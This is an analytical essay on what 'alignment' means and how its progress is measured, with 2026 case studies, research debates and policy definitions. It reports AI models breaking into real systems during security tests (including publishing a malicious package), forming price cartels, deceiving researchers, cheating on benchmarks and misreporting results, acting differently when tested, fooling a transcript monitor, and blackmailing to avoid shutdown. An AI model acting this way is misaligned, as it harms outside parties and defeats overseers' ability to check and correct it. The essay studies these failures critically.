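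Who does the judging has also changed. People judged InstructGPT's answers, while Anthropic relies heavily on an automated audit in which an AI auditor invents a situation, plays the people in it and tries to draw bad behavior out of the model being tested. Another AI then grades the result. In one such test, Anthropic ran 12 scenarios five times each on every model, and the grader scored each run from 1 (most aligned) to 10. Automation allows far more testing than people could do by hand, but the company's researchers can check only some of the grades.

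### "Our most aligned model"

In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic called the model "our most aligned model to date on our automated behavioral audit". The last five words limit the claim to one set of tests, but people can easily drop them when repeating it. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) noted in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* that OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra, released in September, its "most aligned model". They pointed out that companies often test different things, and that even when two companies report the same benchmark, they may use different versions, tools or settings. Each company compares its new model with its own earlier ones, so both claims could be true and a customer still couldn't tell which model behaves better.

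In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in the card for Mythos 5 that the model behaved roughly as well as Opus 4.8 and was more aligned than other developers' models, though it still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. In at least one outside test, Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 for general use, behaved worse than Opus 4.8. Andon Labs had models run simulated businesses, and NeuronFeed reports that Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8, though twelve runs is a small sample.

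### Breaking into real systems

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during security tests. The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to find secret information on a target machine. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected.

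Mythos 5 tried to reach its target by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It first found an email service that PyPI would accept and registered an account. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new software. One machine leaked a password, which the model used to enter a real company's database. Opus 4.7 found a real company whose name nearly matched its fictional target's, downloaded the company's user data and deleted an account.

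Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. The models had written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic concluded that they believed it. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* and judged the behavior misaligned. It now thought it had been wrong to make such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model wrote.

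The new conclusion is based mainly on experiments with the transcripts. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and the copies classified 79 percent of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described incoming evidence as real in only about 1 percent of its steps. The researchers also replayed the moment before the model committed to its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it kept acting outside its sandbox just as often. It abandoned its original route only when a line in the output explicitly stated that it had reached a live machine on the public internet.

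These results nearly meet the test for misalignment that Chen and colleagues proposed for Codex. Mythos 5 could tell real evidence from simulated evidence, and it could stop, so its failure was not simply a lack of ability. The long transcript may also have impaired its judgment. When the researchers inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope, the model stopped 90 percent of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40 percent if it came three turns earlier.

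Anthropic called the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness. Neither involved a hidden goal. The models kept working on their assigned exercises, did not hide their actions, and in one incident tried eight times to give up. Opus 4.7 mostly stopped attacking when its surroundings made clear that it had no permission, even though it had already recognized the company as real. Both faults are failures of intent alignment, because Anthropic did not want its models to attack strangers, but they are very different from the scheming by a superintelligence that many of the first people to use the word "alignment" feared.

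### When the rankings disagree

Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The company had never tested models on a security exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and could not be solved within the rules. It later built one with a realistic but simulated internet and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system. A second test gave models ordinary programming work that they could not finish without probing or breaking a sandbox.

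| Model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 had looked roughly equal in June, but Mythos 5 did severe harm more than twice as often in the security exercise. Sonnet 5 had ranked below recent Opus and Mythos models on alignment in its card, yet here it had the lowest rate of all, well below that of Opus 5, the "most aligned" model in July. Perhaps Sonnet 5 was less able to carry out an attack. Results also differ between the two columns, since Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox but did severe harm in a third of the security exercises.

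Anthropic warns against reading too much into the exact rates or the order of the models. The auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior, and nobody knows how often such situations come up in real use. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also acted harmfully only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. These are good reasons not to call Sonnet 5 the best-aligned Claude model, and they also apply to a favorable ranking from the same kind of audit.

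### A canceled release and a cheating benchmark

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, soon after GPT-6 Astra. On September 28 it confirmed that it had dropped the release because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarized a Wall Street Journal report that in internal tests the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI used "misalignment" to mean the first of these faults when it introduced InstructGPT, while the other two are closer to what people feared from AI in 2014.

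The new model was also supposed to be much better at working without human help, so OpenAI was giving up something it could have sold. That makes the decision better evidence of concern for safety than training that customers would pay for anyway. The decision also treated alignment as a minimum standard. This is more useful than calling a model "most aligned", which only ranks it against earlier ones, because a minimum standard can stop a release even if the new model beats them all.

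Outsiders also run their own tests. Goodhart Labs is building a benchmark of how often agents cheat on their tasks. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the benchmark's results for Fable 5.2. The model cheated in about 10 percent of runs, mostly in two test environments, while the next-best model, Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30 percent. Fable had also misdescribed its solutions, claiming numbers slightly different from those in its code. Its account looked fine, so peralice at first thought the graders had flagged honest runs by mistake.

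In another experiment, peralice put models in a situation designed to tempt them to cheat. Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days and tried only one sentence, and peralice called the results very tentative. If they hold up, a low cheating rate could mean either that a model is honest or that it has recognized the test.

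### From a score to a promise

A test score describes what a model did in a test, but people who hear that a model is "aligned" take it as a claim about how the model will behave when they later use it at work. Assurance is whatever justifies predicting that behavior from the test score. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger argues that companies cannot justify this prediction, and that when they call a model aligned they mean only that it seems aligned to them. After the break-ins, Anthropic conceded that its models are not "perfectly aligned" (quoted in TechSpot). Krueger would reply that no AI has ever been perfectly aligned, and that nobody can answer the real question of how much alignment is enough.

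One difficulty is that averages hide rare failures. Suppose a company gives an assistant 10,000 tasks, of which 50 are impossible to finish without breaking into someone else's system. The old version makes some minor mistake, such as flattering the user, in 2 percent of the 9,950 ordinary tasks and does something severely harmful in 39 percent of the other 50. That comes to 199 minor failures and about 20 severe ones. The new version halves the first rate to 1 percent, but its second rate is 82 percent, so it has about 100 minor failures and 41 severe ones. (The rates of 39 and 82 percent are those of Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulation, and the other numbers are invented.)

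The overall failure rate has fallen from 2.2 to 1.4 percent, and a chart of it would show a more aligned model. The expected harm from using the assistant is

$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_s p(s)\,m(s)\,h(s)$$

where $s$ is a kind of situation, $p(s)$ is how many times it comes up in use, $m(s)$ is how often the model misbehaves in it, and $h(s)$ is the damage each time. If a severe failure does as much damage as 100 minor ones, the harm rises from about 2,150 to about 4,200 units, so the "more aligned" version does almost twice as much damage. A simple average goes wrong in two ways: it counts every failure equally, and it uses the mix of situations in the test, which may differ from the mix in use. If the test had contained none of the 50 impossible tasks, the failure rate would have appeared to fall by half.

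More testing helps only up to a point. If a model completes 1,000 tasks without a failure, and the tasks are a random sample of real use, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent at 95 percent confidence, or 3,000 failures in a million tasks. An audit is also not a random sample, because somebody has to think of the situations in it.

The other difficulty is that a model may behave differently because it recognizes a test. In its audit for the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic looked for signs of this using tools that read a model's internal activity. A judge gives each transcript a score from 1 to 10, and 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of being tested to something the model did (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). For Mythos 5.2, 43 percent of transcripts scored at least 6, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1.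 cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction.

A test may make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, and a reader who sees only the score cannot correct for either error. Gravity7's 2026 essay *The Evaluative Other* contrasts two findings. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that a model's reasoning about being evaluated made it take fewer covert actions. Later, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind found that Gemini took more unethical actions when it treated an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a capture-the-flag exercise.

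### The developers' answer

Anthropic does not claim that its audit proves a model safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, instead builds a chain of claims about whether misaligned models could cause a catastrophe. It argues that

- its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they are concealing
- the misalignment it knows about should do little harm
- severe misalignment that runs through all of a model's behavior, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely
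- misalignment that appears only in certain contexts should also do little harm, and monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

The last claim is the reply to the worked example. A model may fail badly in rare situations, but a catastrophe also requires the safeguards to fail. Along with the audit, Anthropic bases the third claim on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, and what it knows about the training. It also lists ways the argument could be wrong, such as models recognizing tests more often than it thinks.

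This answer is much better than a score, but its parts are less independent than they look. If earlier audits missed something, experience with earlier models is a weaker guide too. The break-ins also tested the safeguards. Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors reliably caught such behavior, and that the filters on the public version of Fable 5 would have stopped the three incidents it studied in depth. But one monitor, which reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model kept describing the internet as simulated in its written reasoning and the monitor made the same mistake. When researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

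Anthropic has since added the new scenarios to its pre-release tests and is strengthening that monitor. In its September card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of the incidents. It also acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to build tests that give a representative picture of how a model behaves in use, and cites this as one reason to slow the development of the most advanced AI.

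Outside checks on the argument are only beginning. METR reviewed the misalignment section of the August report, but *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight. The reviewers had only Anthropic's internal report. They worked under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For a review of the break-ins, Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks, and the employees may share confidential information.

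## Did the word lead people to think the problem was solved?

Some researchers now believe that alignment is mostly solved or will turn out to be easy, but there is little evidence that the word misled them. They usually specify which kind of alignment they mean and argue from how today's models behave. The general public's view is harder to know because nobody appears to have surveyed people on whether they think the problem is solved. It is easier to document that some people mistake alignment for a polite name for censorship.

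### Who is confused?

In *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, plex argues that many people in AI safety have "a false sense of security" because they mistake progress on assistants for progress on superintelligence. plex estimates that only some tens of people worldwide work on the main obstacles to aligning a superintelligence. Work on assistants is more common, plex says, because it suits the labs' expertise, gives quick feedback, makes products more useful, and is easier for funders to judge. But these reasons would all apply even if every researcher understood the difference. One reader who understood it still asked for evidence that current methods would fail on more capable models.

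Grietzer (2024) also wrote in *The problem with the word alignment* that the concept creates "bias and confusion", but argued this by analyzing the concept and did not study people who had misunderstood it.

The only figures come from the Twitter polls in which people split about evenly on whether alignment means making AI "good" or making it "aimable". These polls are weak evidence even about the word's meaning, because the respondents chose to take part and probably came mostly from the pollster's own circle. They also don't show whether anyone thought the problem was solved, since a person who thinks alignment means making AI good may believe that nobody has come close to doing it.

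Public explanations of alignment vary. Jonker and Gomstyn's *What is AI alignment?* (2024), on IBM's website, defines it as encoding human values and goals into models "to make them as helpful, safe and reliable as possible". Someone who knew only this definition could reasonably think alignment is a kind of quality control. The Conversation's *What is AI alignment?* (2023) explains that advocates of alignment think failure could lead to human extinction.

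Recent news coverage has not been reassuring. In September 2026, *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (Revell, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive had named losing control of alignment as one of the two risks. The same month, *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) covered a researcher who had just quit Anthropic and said that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all". A senior colleague publicly agreed. After OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reported Russell's doubts and described the model as deceptive and "otherwise misaligned".

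Headlines show that prominent people in the industry were not telling the public that the problem was solved, and that journalists used "misaligned" to describe more than rudeness. They don't show what readers believed.

### Telling a machine what we mean

Optimists rightly point out that people can now describe goals to an AI in plain English instead of defining them in code. In 2014, Bostrom wrote that a programmer who wanted an AI to promote happiness would have to define happiness in the AI's programming language, and ultimately in mathematical operations and memory addresses. He thought it hopeless to write out a full set of human values this way. In a 2017 talk, Soares described Mickey Mouse telling an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and ending up with a flooded room, which he called "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. If someone today asks a language model to plan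 how to fill a cauldron, the plan will stop the water at the top.

A writer on LessWrong argued in 2026 that this proves alignment is tractable. The writer divides the problem into four parts: choosing values, getting them into the system, keeping anything from erasing or overriding them, and making sure they lead to acceptable results in many situations over a long time. The writer thinks language models have transformed the second part. Nobody had to define "happiness" for them, because they learned the word from how people use it. InstructGPT then showed that training on people's judgments could get a model to act on what it had learned, and Anthropic later did something similar with a short list of written principles. In one of the writer's examples, a child asks where to find the farm their dog went to, and the model infers that it should tell the child to ask their parents.

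The writer warned that "tractable" does not mean "solved". Users can still trick models into abandoning their values, companies may not choose good values, and a model whose memory resets after each conversation only has to stay aligned for a short time.

However, the writer exaggerated the break with the past by claiming that much or all earlier thinking assumed that nobody could convey human values to a computer. In its agenda, MIRI did call it implausible to write out an operator's full intentions in machine-readable form. But it proposed that a machine could learn them from data, just as a program can learn to recognize cats without a handwritten rule. Language models partly achieved what MIRI had hoped for, and earlier than expected. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not predict that AI would become so good with language so soon.

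Matthew Barnett made a narrower argument in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He thought GPT-4 should persuade MIRI's researchers that alignment was easier than they had believed, and he distinguished three achievements:

- an AI understands human values
- people can get the AI to tell them reliably which outcomes are good
- the AI cares about bringing those outcomes about.

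Barnett agreed that MIRI had never considered the first to be the hard part, and he did not claim the third for GPT-4. On the second, he argued that GPT-4 answered moral questions about as sensibly as an average person, so it was on the way to providing the measure of good and bad outcomes that earlier researchers had not known how to write down.

### Understanding and caring

The usual reply is that an AI can understand people's values without sharing them. A con artist, for example, needs to understand what his victims want. Someone responding to the optimistic post *Alignment is not that hard* wrote, "The issue is whether it cares." MIRI's agenda had already made this point with the example of contraception, which people use even though they understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction.

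One reader of Barnett's post suggested an answer Barnett might give. Yudkowsky had argued that human values are so complicated that an AI would be very unlikely to end up with them by chance. But if a language model can already judge what is good, the instruction can be as short as "do what the model judges to be good." This makes the target easier to describe but doesn't ensure that a powerful AI will aim at it. An AI that searched for whatever the model rated most highly might also find outcomes that the model overrates. OpenAI faced a small version of this problem with its reward model and used the penalty for drift to limit it.

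Commercial models don't just understand what people mean, though; they usually act on it too. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett considered whether GPT-4 was only predicting human morality, or lying about its motives. He found it more plausible that alignment simply generalizes well, as good character tends to in a person. He added that this would not immediately show that AI smarter than people would be easy to align. Good behavior is some evidence of good motives, but it is much weaker evidence of how a system will behave when it has new abilities and people can no longer check its work.

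### Alignment by default

A few researchers have gone further, including Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. In *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, he argues that intent alignment "is basically happening", though he says he is not fully convinced. He describes today's models as nice and somewhat naive, like the world's smartest 12-year-old.

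One of Garriga-Alonso's examples is a test by Apollo Research in which a model trading shares receives a tip about a merger while its managers press it for results, and illegally trades on the tip. He thinks the model reasonably guessed that its managers wanted this. The model almost never did it when the instructions strongly discouraged such conduct, and did it nearly every time when they encouraged it. He also cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model against a lie detector that read its internal activity, and the rate of lying fell from 25 to 5 percent.

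He considers the objection that models may behave well only because they are too weak to take over. He answers that they are also too weak to hide a plot in their written reasoning, and that nobody has seen them plan a takeover there.

The later break-ins by Claude models weaken this answer, because Anthropic had to withdraw a conclusion it had drawn from its models' written reasoning. They also count against Garriga-Alonso's view that models keep getting better at following their developers' intentions. The break-ins do not contradict his claim about scheming, since Anthropic found no hidden goal.

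Transformer also reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, who directs a program at a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Even a 5 percent chance is too high for the problem to count as solved.

Neither man appears to have been misled by the word. Garriga-Alonso specifies that he means intent alignment, and Dalrymple's estimate is about extinction, so it doesn't depend on how anyone defines "alignment". Both may be too optimistic, but clearer vocabulary would not change their evidence.

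### Leike and Hubinger

Two of Anthropic's alignment researchers published posts within two months of each other that agree on more than they seem to. Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* came out in November 2025. Jan Leike, who had moved to Anthropic from OpenAI, published *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026, with a subtitle adding that it "increasingly looks solvable".

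Leike recalls growing nervous in early 2025, because models trained with more reinforcement learning were cheating on coding tests, lying, and blackmailing people in experiments to avoid being shut down. Over the next months, each new Anthropic model scored better on the company's automated audits. Sonnet 4.5 did better than the models released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, did better than Sonnet 4.5. Leike was most impressed by how well simple remedies worked. After Anthropic added training data to discourage blackmail and similar behavior, the rate of such behavior in its tests fell to essentially zero.

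In this part of the post, "aligned" means that a model behaves well in an audit. Leike calls the audit very imperfect but the best measure available. The break-ins later showed how much the audit could miss.

Leike uses "superalignment" for a different problem, aligning systems whose actions people can no longer understand, and he calls it unsolved. He doesn't expect people to solve it directly. He plans to build a model that is as good at alignment research as Anthropic's own staff and trustworthy enough to be left to do it. People could still understand that model's work, and it could then work out how to align its successors. A commenter objected that science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes. If one model did most of the research, it could make the same errors of judgment throughout, from the code to the choice of which results to plot, and there would be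 no independent group to notice them.

Hubinger is even more complimentary about current models, most of which he considers "pretty well aligned." If he had to choose between the values that Claude 3 Opus would arrive at after ideal reflection and those of an average person, he would probably pick Claude's, though he finds it a close call. He is judging value alignment, which is a more demanding standard than good behavior in an audit.

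What he calls hard is making systems smarter than people behave well for the right reasons, including where nobody can check. He divides this into two problems. Outer alignment is the problem of supervising a system smarter than its supervisors, which he thinks nobody has really faced yet. Inner alignment is the problem of making sure that good behavior carries over into new situations. In early 2024 he had listed three ways it might fail, with the chance that each would be catastrophic:

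- Pre-training alone produces a misaligned model (5 to 10 percent, since lowered to between 1 and 5).
- Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned persona, a character the model has learned to play (10 to 15 percent).
- Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world produces an agent with goals of its own (20 to 25 percent).

Researchers have encountered the second problem, but Hubinger thinks only in its easy form. The bad personas seen so far are easy to detect, partly because they resemble evil machines from fiction. Weak models imitate a superintelligence badly, so training doesn't favor that persona. A stronger model could imitate one well, and a misaligned superintelligent persona would be much better at hiding.

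The third possibility worries him most. Companies have good commercial reasons to train AI on jobs like running a business for months, which reward gaining money and influence. With enough of this training, a model might develop lasting goals. It would then have a reason to fake good behavior so that nobody changed those goals, and if it faked well enough, training would no longer correct them.

A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* disputed Hubinger's view that the evidence so far reveals little about the hard part. The commenter wrote that earlier pessimists had expected advanced AI to pursue its goals ruthlessly, but today's models look more like crowds of human characters. That is a fair point against what the pessimists expected, but Hubinger's third scenario is about how a kind of training that is not yet common might affect such models.

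Leike and Hubinger both say that current models are fairly well aligned and that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. They differ mainly in tone and in how much they expect automated research to help. Hubinger supports Leike's plan but wants human researchers to keep working on the hard problems, because aligning the automated researcher may require solving some of them first.

Others make the same distinction and reach different conclusions. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 essay, guesses that researchers are 10 to 20 percent of the way to solving alignment and will probably not finish in time. In *Why I support prosaic alignment* (November 2026), Halberstadt wrote that the methods used on today's models ("prosaic" alignment) will not carry over to superintelligence. He supports them anyway, because they might keep AI safe enough for long enough to solve the theoretical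 problem. He notes that AI with only this kind of alignment has already proved the Riemann hypothesis. But mathematicians can check a proof line by line, and there is no comparable way to check a proposed solution to alignment.

### Alignment as censorship

In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT came out, Christiano's *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* warned of a different misunderstanding. He feared that companies would use alignment techniques to make their models "extremely conservative and inoffensive", and that people who disliked the result would turn against alignment itself. He put the total risk of an irreversible AI catastrophe at around 10 to 20 percent, and did not want a dispute over corporate policy to undermine efforts to prevent it.

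Christiano distinguished the ability to steer a model from the choice of where to steer it. If developers solved the technical problem, one company could sell a model that wrote erotica or gave political opinions, and another could sell one that refused. He did not object to applying the techniques to existing models. He called ChatGPT misaligned because it made up facts and defended them when challenged, and he was particularly interested in training AI to be honest.

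One participant in the discussion thought a backlash might be justified, because if only a few companies can afford to build the best models, helping them control those models could give them enormous cultural power. Christiano replied that people who worry about this should oppose particular uses of AI, or its development, instead of hoping that nobody can control it.

Stephen Casper, another researcher, accepted Christiano's warning but thought it "overwhelmingly clear" that a bigger source of hostility was the safety community's neglect of present problems such as bias, self-driving cars and recommendation systems. He argued that work on these would be valuable in itself, produce methods and laws useful against larger dangers, and win allies. His evidence about the hostility was fairly thin. He had recently talked with a number of people outside the community who were sympathetic but felt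 that it dismissed their concerns.

A commenter gave Casper the opposite advice, arguing that people worried about extinction should keep their distance from researchers on bias because many of the engineers building AI regarded those researchers as "annoying scolds and culture warriors". Christiano replied that he agreed with most of what Casper wrote, but did not want to win support by letting people think his research was meant for self-driving cars.

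### Did the backlash come?

Some of the backlash had begun by the time Christiano wrote. One person commented under his post that alignment seemed to have turned into "forcing AI to express the correct politics". Someone replied that honesty and helpfulness were each a bigger part of the alignment work on ChatGPT than political correctness. Another commenter described users' anger at Stable Diffusion 2.0, an image generator that its developer had delayed to retrain it without sexual images. The commenter knew of someone who had bought a powerful machine to train models independently. The episode shows frustration with sanitized AI, but the anger was not necessarily about alignment, since the developer had filtered the training images, which is different from aligning a finished model.

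The larger backlash was political, and much of it was aimed at "AI safety" rather than "alignment". In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, Krueger argues that early safety and alignment work on language models made it easier for opponents to equate safety with "wokeness", because that work had racial and gender bias among its main targets. He isn't sure how well this tactic has worked, and thinks confusion over the term has not badly damaged the debate. The complaint reached official policy when the US government issued an order against "woke AI".

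These events fit Christiano's warning better than Casper's diagnosis. More work on bias would hardly have won over people who resented the focus on it. Casper may still have been right about researchers in AI ethics, who complained that the safety community ignored them. Nobody seems to have measured either group's hostility, so there is no good way to tell which did more harm.

### Does confusion always make things look better?

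In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger lists five confusions caused by the word "alignment" and claims that all of them make the situation seem better than it is. The table gives invented examples of how each confusion could make the situation seem better or worse than it is.

| Confusion | How it could make things look better | How it could make things look worse |
|---|---|---|
| Treating alignment and assurance as the same | People take a model that passes its tests to be proven safe | People call a model misaligned only because nobody can verify its motives |
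| Calling a model "aligned" without saying how aligned | People overlook the faults that remain | People take one bad answer as proof that alignment has failed |
| Confusing obedient tools with agents that people could trust with great power | A reliable translation app makes people trust an AI that runs a company | Fear of an AI that runs a company makes people distrust a translation app |
| Suggesting that current methods will work on superintelligence | People take success with chatbots as success with the hard problem | No obvious way, since the suggestion is itself optimistic |
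| Treating technical alignment as the same as preventing catastrophe | People forget about coups and harmful competition | People see every failure of alignment as a step toward extinction, even if monitoring would stop the harm |

Krueger's claim is accurate for the remarks he has in mind, such as a researcher saying that a model is "very aligned" or that "alignment is going well". Companies make such remarks more often than their critics do, so the confusions probably mislead people toward optimism more often than toward alarm. But the same ambiguity can help a critic who says "alignment is unsolved", if listeners conclude that the assistant on their phone is out of control.

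The second confusion also affects the question of whether alignment is "solved". *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* compares hoping to solve alignment permanently to expecting a paper called "How to Achieve Permanent Marital Bliss". If alignment comes in degrees and needs constant upkeep, neither "solved" nor "unsolved" describes it well.

Krueger's list doesn't include the word's association with censorship, which only partly contradicts him. The association makes the companies' work look worse than it is, and people who make it don't think a dangerous problem has been solved. But they may not believe there ever was one, and so may underestimate the risk as much as people who trust the label "aligned". The association could also affect what people build. One of Christiano's commenters wanted OpenAI to state prominently that ChatGPT was aligned to raters the company had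 chosen, so that frustrated users would blame OpenAI. Otherwise, the commenter feared, some of those users might decide not to align their own models, even with themselves.

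## What does "alignment" mean in laws and government documents?

Governments use "alignment" to mean three main things: keeping advanced AI under human control, getting a model to do what its user or developer intends, and making its answers conform to values or political principles that a government approves. Only some official texts define the word, and the European Union's main AI law uses it in two senses.

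### Control of advanced systems

At a UK-hosted summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed on a joint statement. The statement, which the UK Government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), warns of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It does not define alignment or specify which humans it means. "Relating to" also leaves it unclear whether poor alignment causes a loss of control or is merely connected with it.

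The phrase appears in a paragraph about the most capable general-purpose models, which also warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Fairness, privacy and bias come up earlier, in a paragraph about risks in daily life. The governments were therefore using "alignment" for something close to what had worried its first users, rather than for making models polite. The vagueness may also have made the statement easier to sign, because countries could agree that AI should follow human intent without agreeing on whose intent should prevail. Kirk and colleagues would call "alignment" in this sense an empty signifier.

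EU lawmakers used the same phrase in the AI Act. In *Recital 110*, as the European Commission publishes it, they listed control "relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that international efforts had identified. They separately listed bias, disinformation and models that copy themselves. A recital explains the reasons for a law. According to *Recitals*, a guide on an unofficial website, it creates no legal duties by itself, but judges and regulators consult it when the wording of an article is unclear.

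*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes control from alignment. A system perfectly aligned with its developer will remain controllable. But a developer might also control an unaligned system with enough other safety measures, just as a bank can limit what a dishonest cashier steals by counting the till every evening. Researchers dispute whether any such measures would be enough for a highly capable system. A government that asks only for control might therefore get it, at least for a while, from a system that isn't aligned.

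### A second meaning in the same law

The EU AI Act also uses "alignment" as the name of a training step. Annex XI requires developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" (roughly, those powerful enough to do large-scale harm) to document any "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". A company can meet this requirement by describing its RLHF, whether or not the training worked, so the documentation doesn't show that the company has dealt with the problem of control. Someone who read the recital and the annex together might mistakenly conclude that it does.

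Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drew finer distinctions in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act, but they are free to show it another way (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The European Commission notes that this chapter concerns only the few companies that make the most advanced models.

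The drafters' list of tendencies that can make a model dangerous has separate entries for "misalignment with human intent" and "misalignment with human values". They gave disregard for fundamental rights as an example of the second. Discriminatory bias, invented information, unreliability, lawlessness and harmful resistance to having one's goals changed also have their own entries. An assistant that writes the fraudster's messages would be misaligned with human values but not with his intent. It might also count as lawless, since the drafters' definition of lawlessness covers disregard for the legally protected interests of people affected. Anthropic's 2021 definition had treated most of these faults as failures of alignment.

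### Whose intentions?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the most inclusive definition. Governments at the Bletchley summit asked for this series of reports, and more than 30 countries and international organizations nominated expert advisers, but the report does not necessarily represent any government's views. Its glossary defines alignment as a model's propensity to use its capabilities "in line with human intentions, values, or norms", and adds that these can be the intentions and values of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context.

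By this definition, the fraudster's assistant is aligned with its user and misaligned with society. That is accurate, but it means "aligned" is unclear unless the speaker says with whom. The definition also applies equally to a chatbot and a superintelligence, since it doesn't specify how powerful the AI must be. The previous year's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had defined misalignment as conflict with human "intentions or values". Adding "norms" covers manners more clearly, since an assistant that answers a grieving widow with a joke breaks a norm even if it does what she asked.

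Bengio and colleagues define RLHF as a technique that lets a system learn "to better align with human values and intentions", so their definition includes the intended result. OpenAI had been more cautious about InstructGPT, claiming only to have aligned it to the preferences of a specific group. However, the 2025 edition directly warned officials against trusting appearances. It defined "deceptive alignment" as misalignment that is hard to detect because the system's behavior looks benign, at least at first.

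The UK's AI Security Institute runs a fund for alignment research called the Alignment Project. The UK Government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a press release from July 2025, describes alignment as making AI behave as designed, follow our goals and always act in our interests. These aims can conflict. Suppose a gambling company designs an assistant to keep customers betting, and a man who has lost his rent money asks it for advice. If it suggests another bet, it is behaving as designed but not in his interests. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, combined the two ideas, saying that alignment aims to get systems to do what people want, "so they are always acting in our best interests".

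The officials made clear that they were worried about future systems. On the project's website, the UK AI Security Institute writes that today's methods for training and controlling AI are "likely insufficient for the systems of tomorrow". Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, warned in the press release that misaligned and highly capable systems could act in ways people can't control. The fund began with just over £15 million. The institute later announced that the fund had grown to £27 million and that it had chosen the first 60 grant recipients.

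Even here, the term "alignment" covers both safety and commerce. The press release offers venture capital for "commercial alignment solutions" and argues that solving alignment would remove a lack of trust, one of the largest barriers to AI adoption. But the government was funding research on a problem it considered unsolved, so it did not treat existing products as the solution.

### Approved values and political neutrality

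President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) deals with choices that companies often make in alignment training, but it never uses the word "alignment". It directs federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

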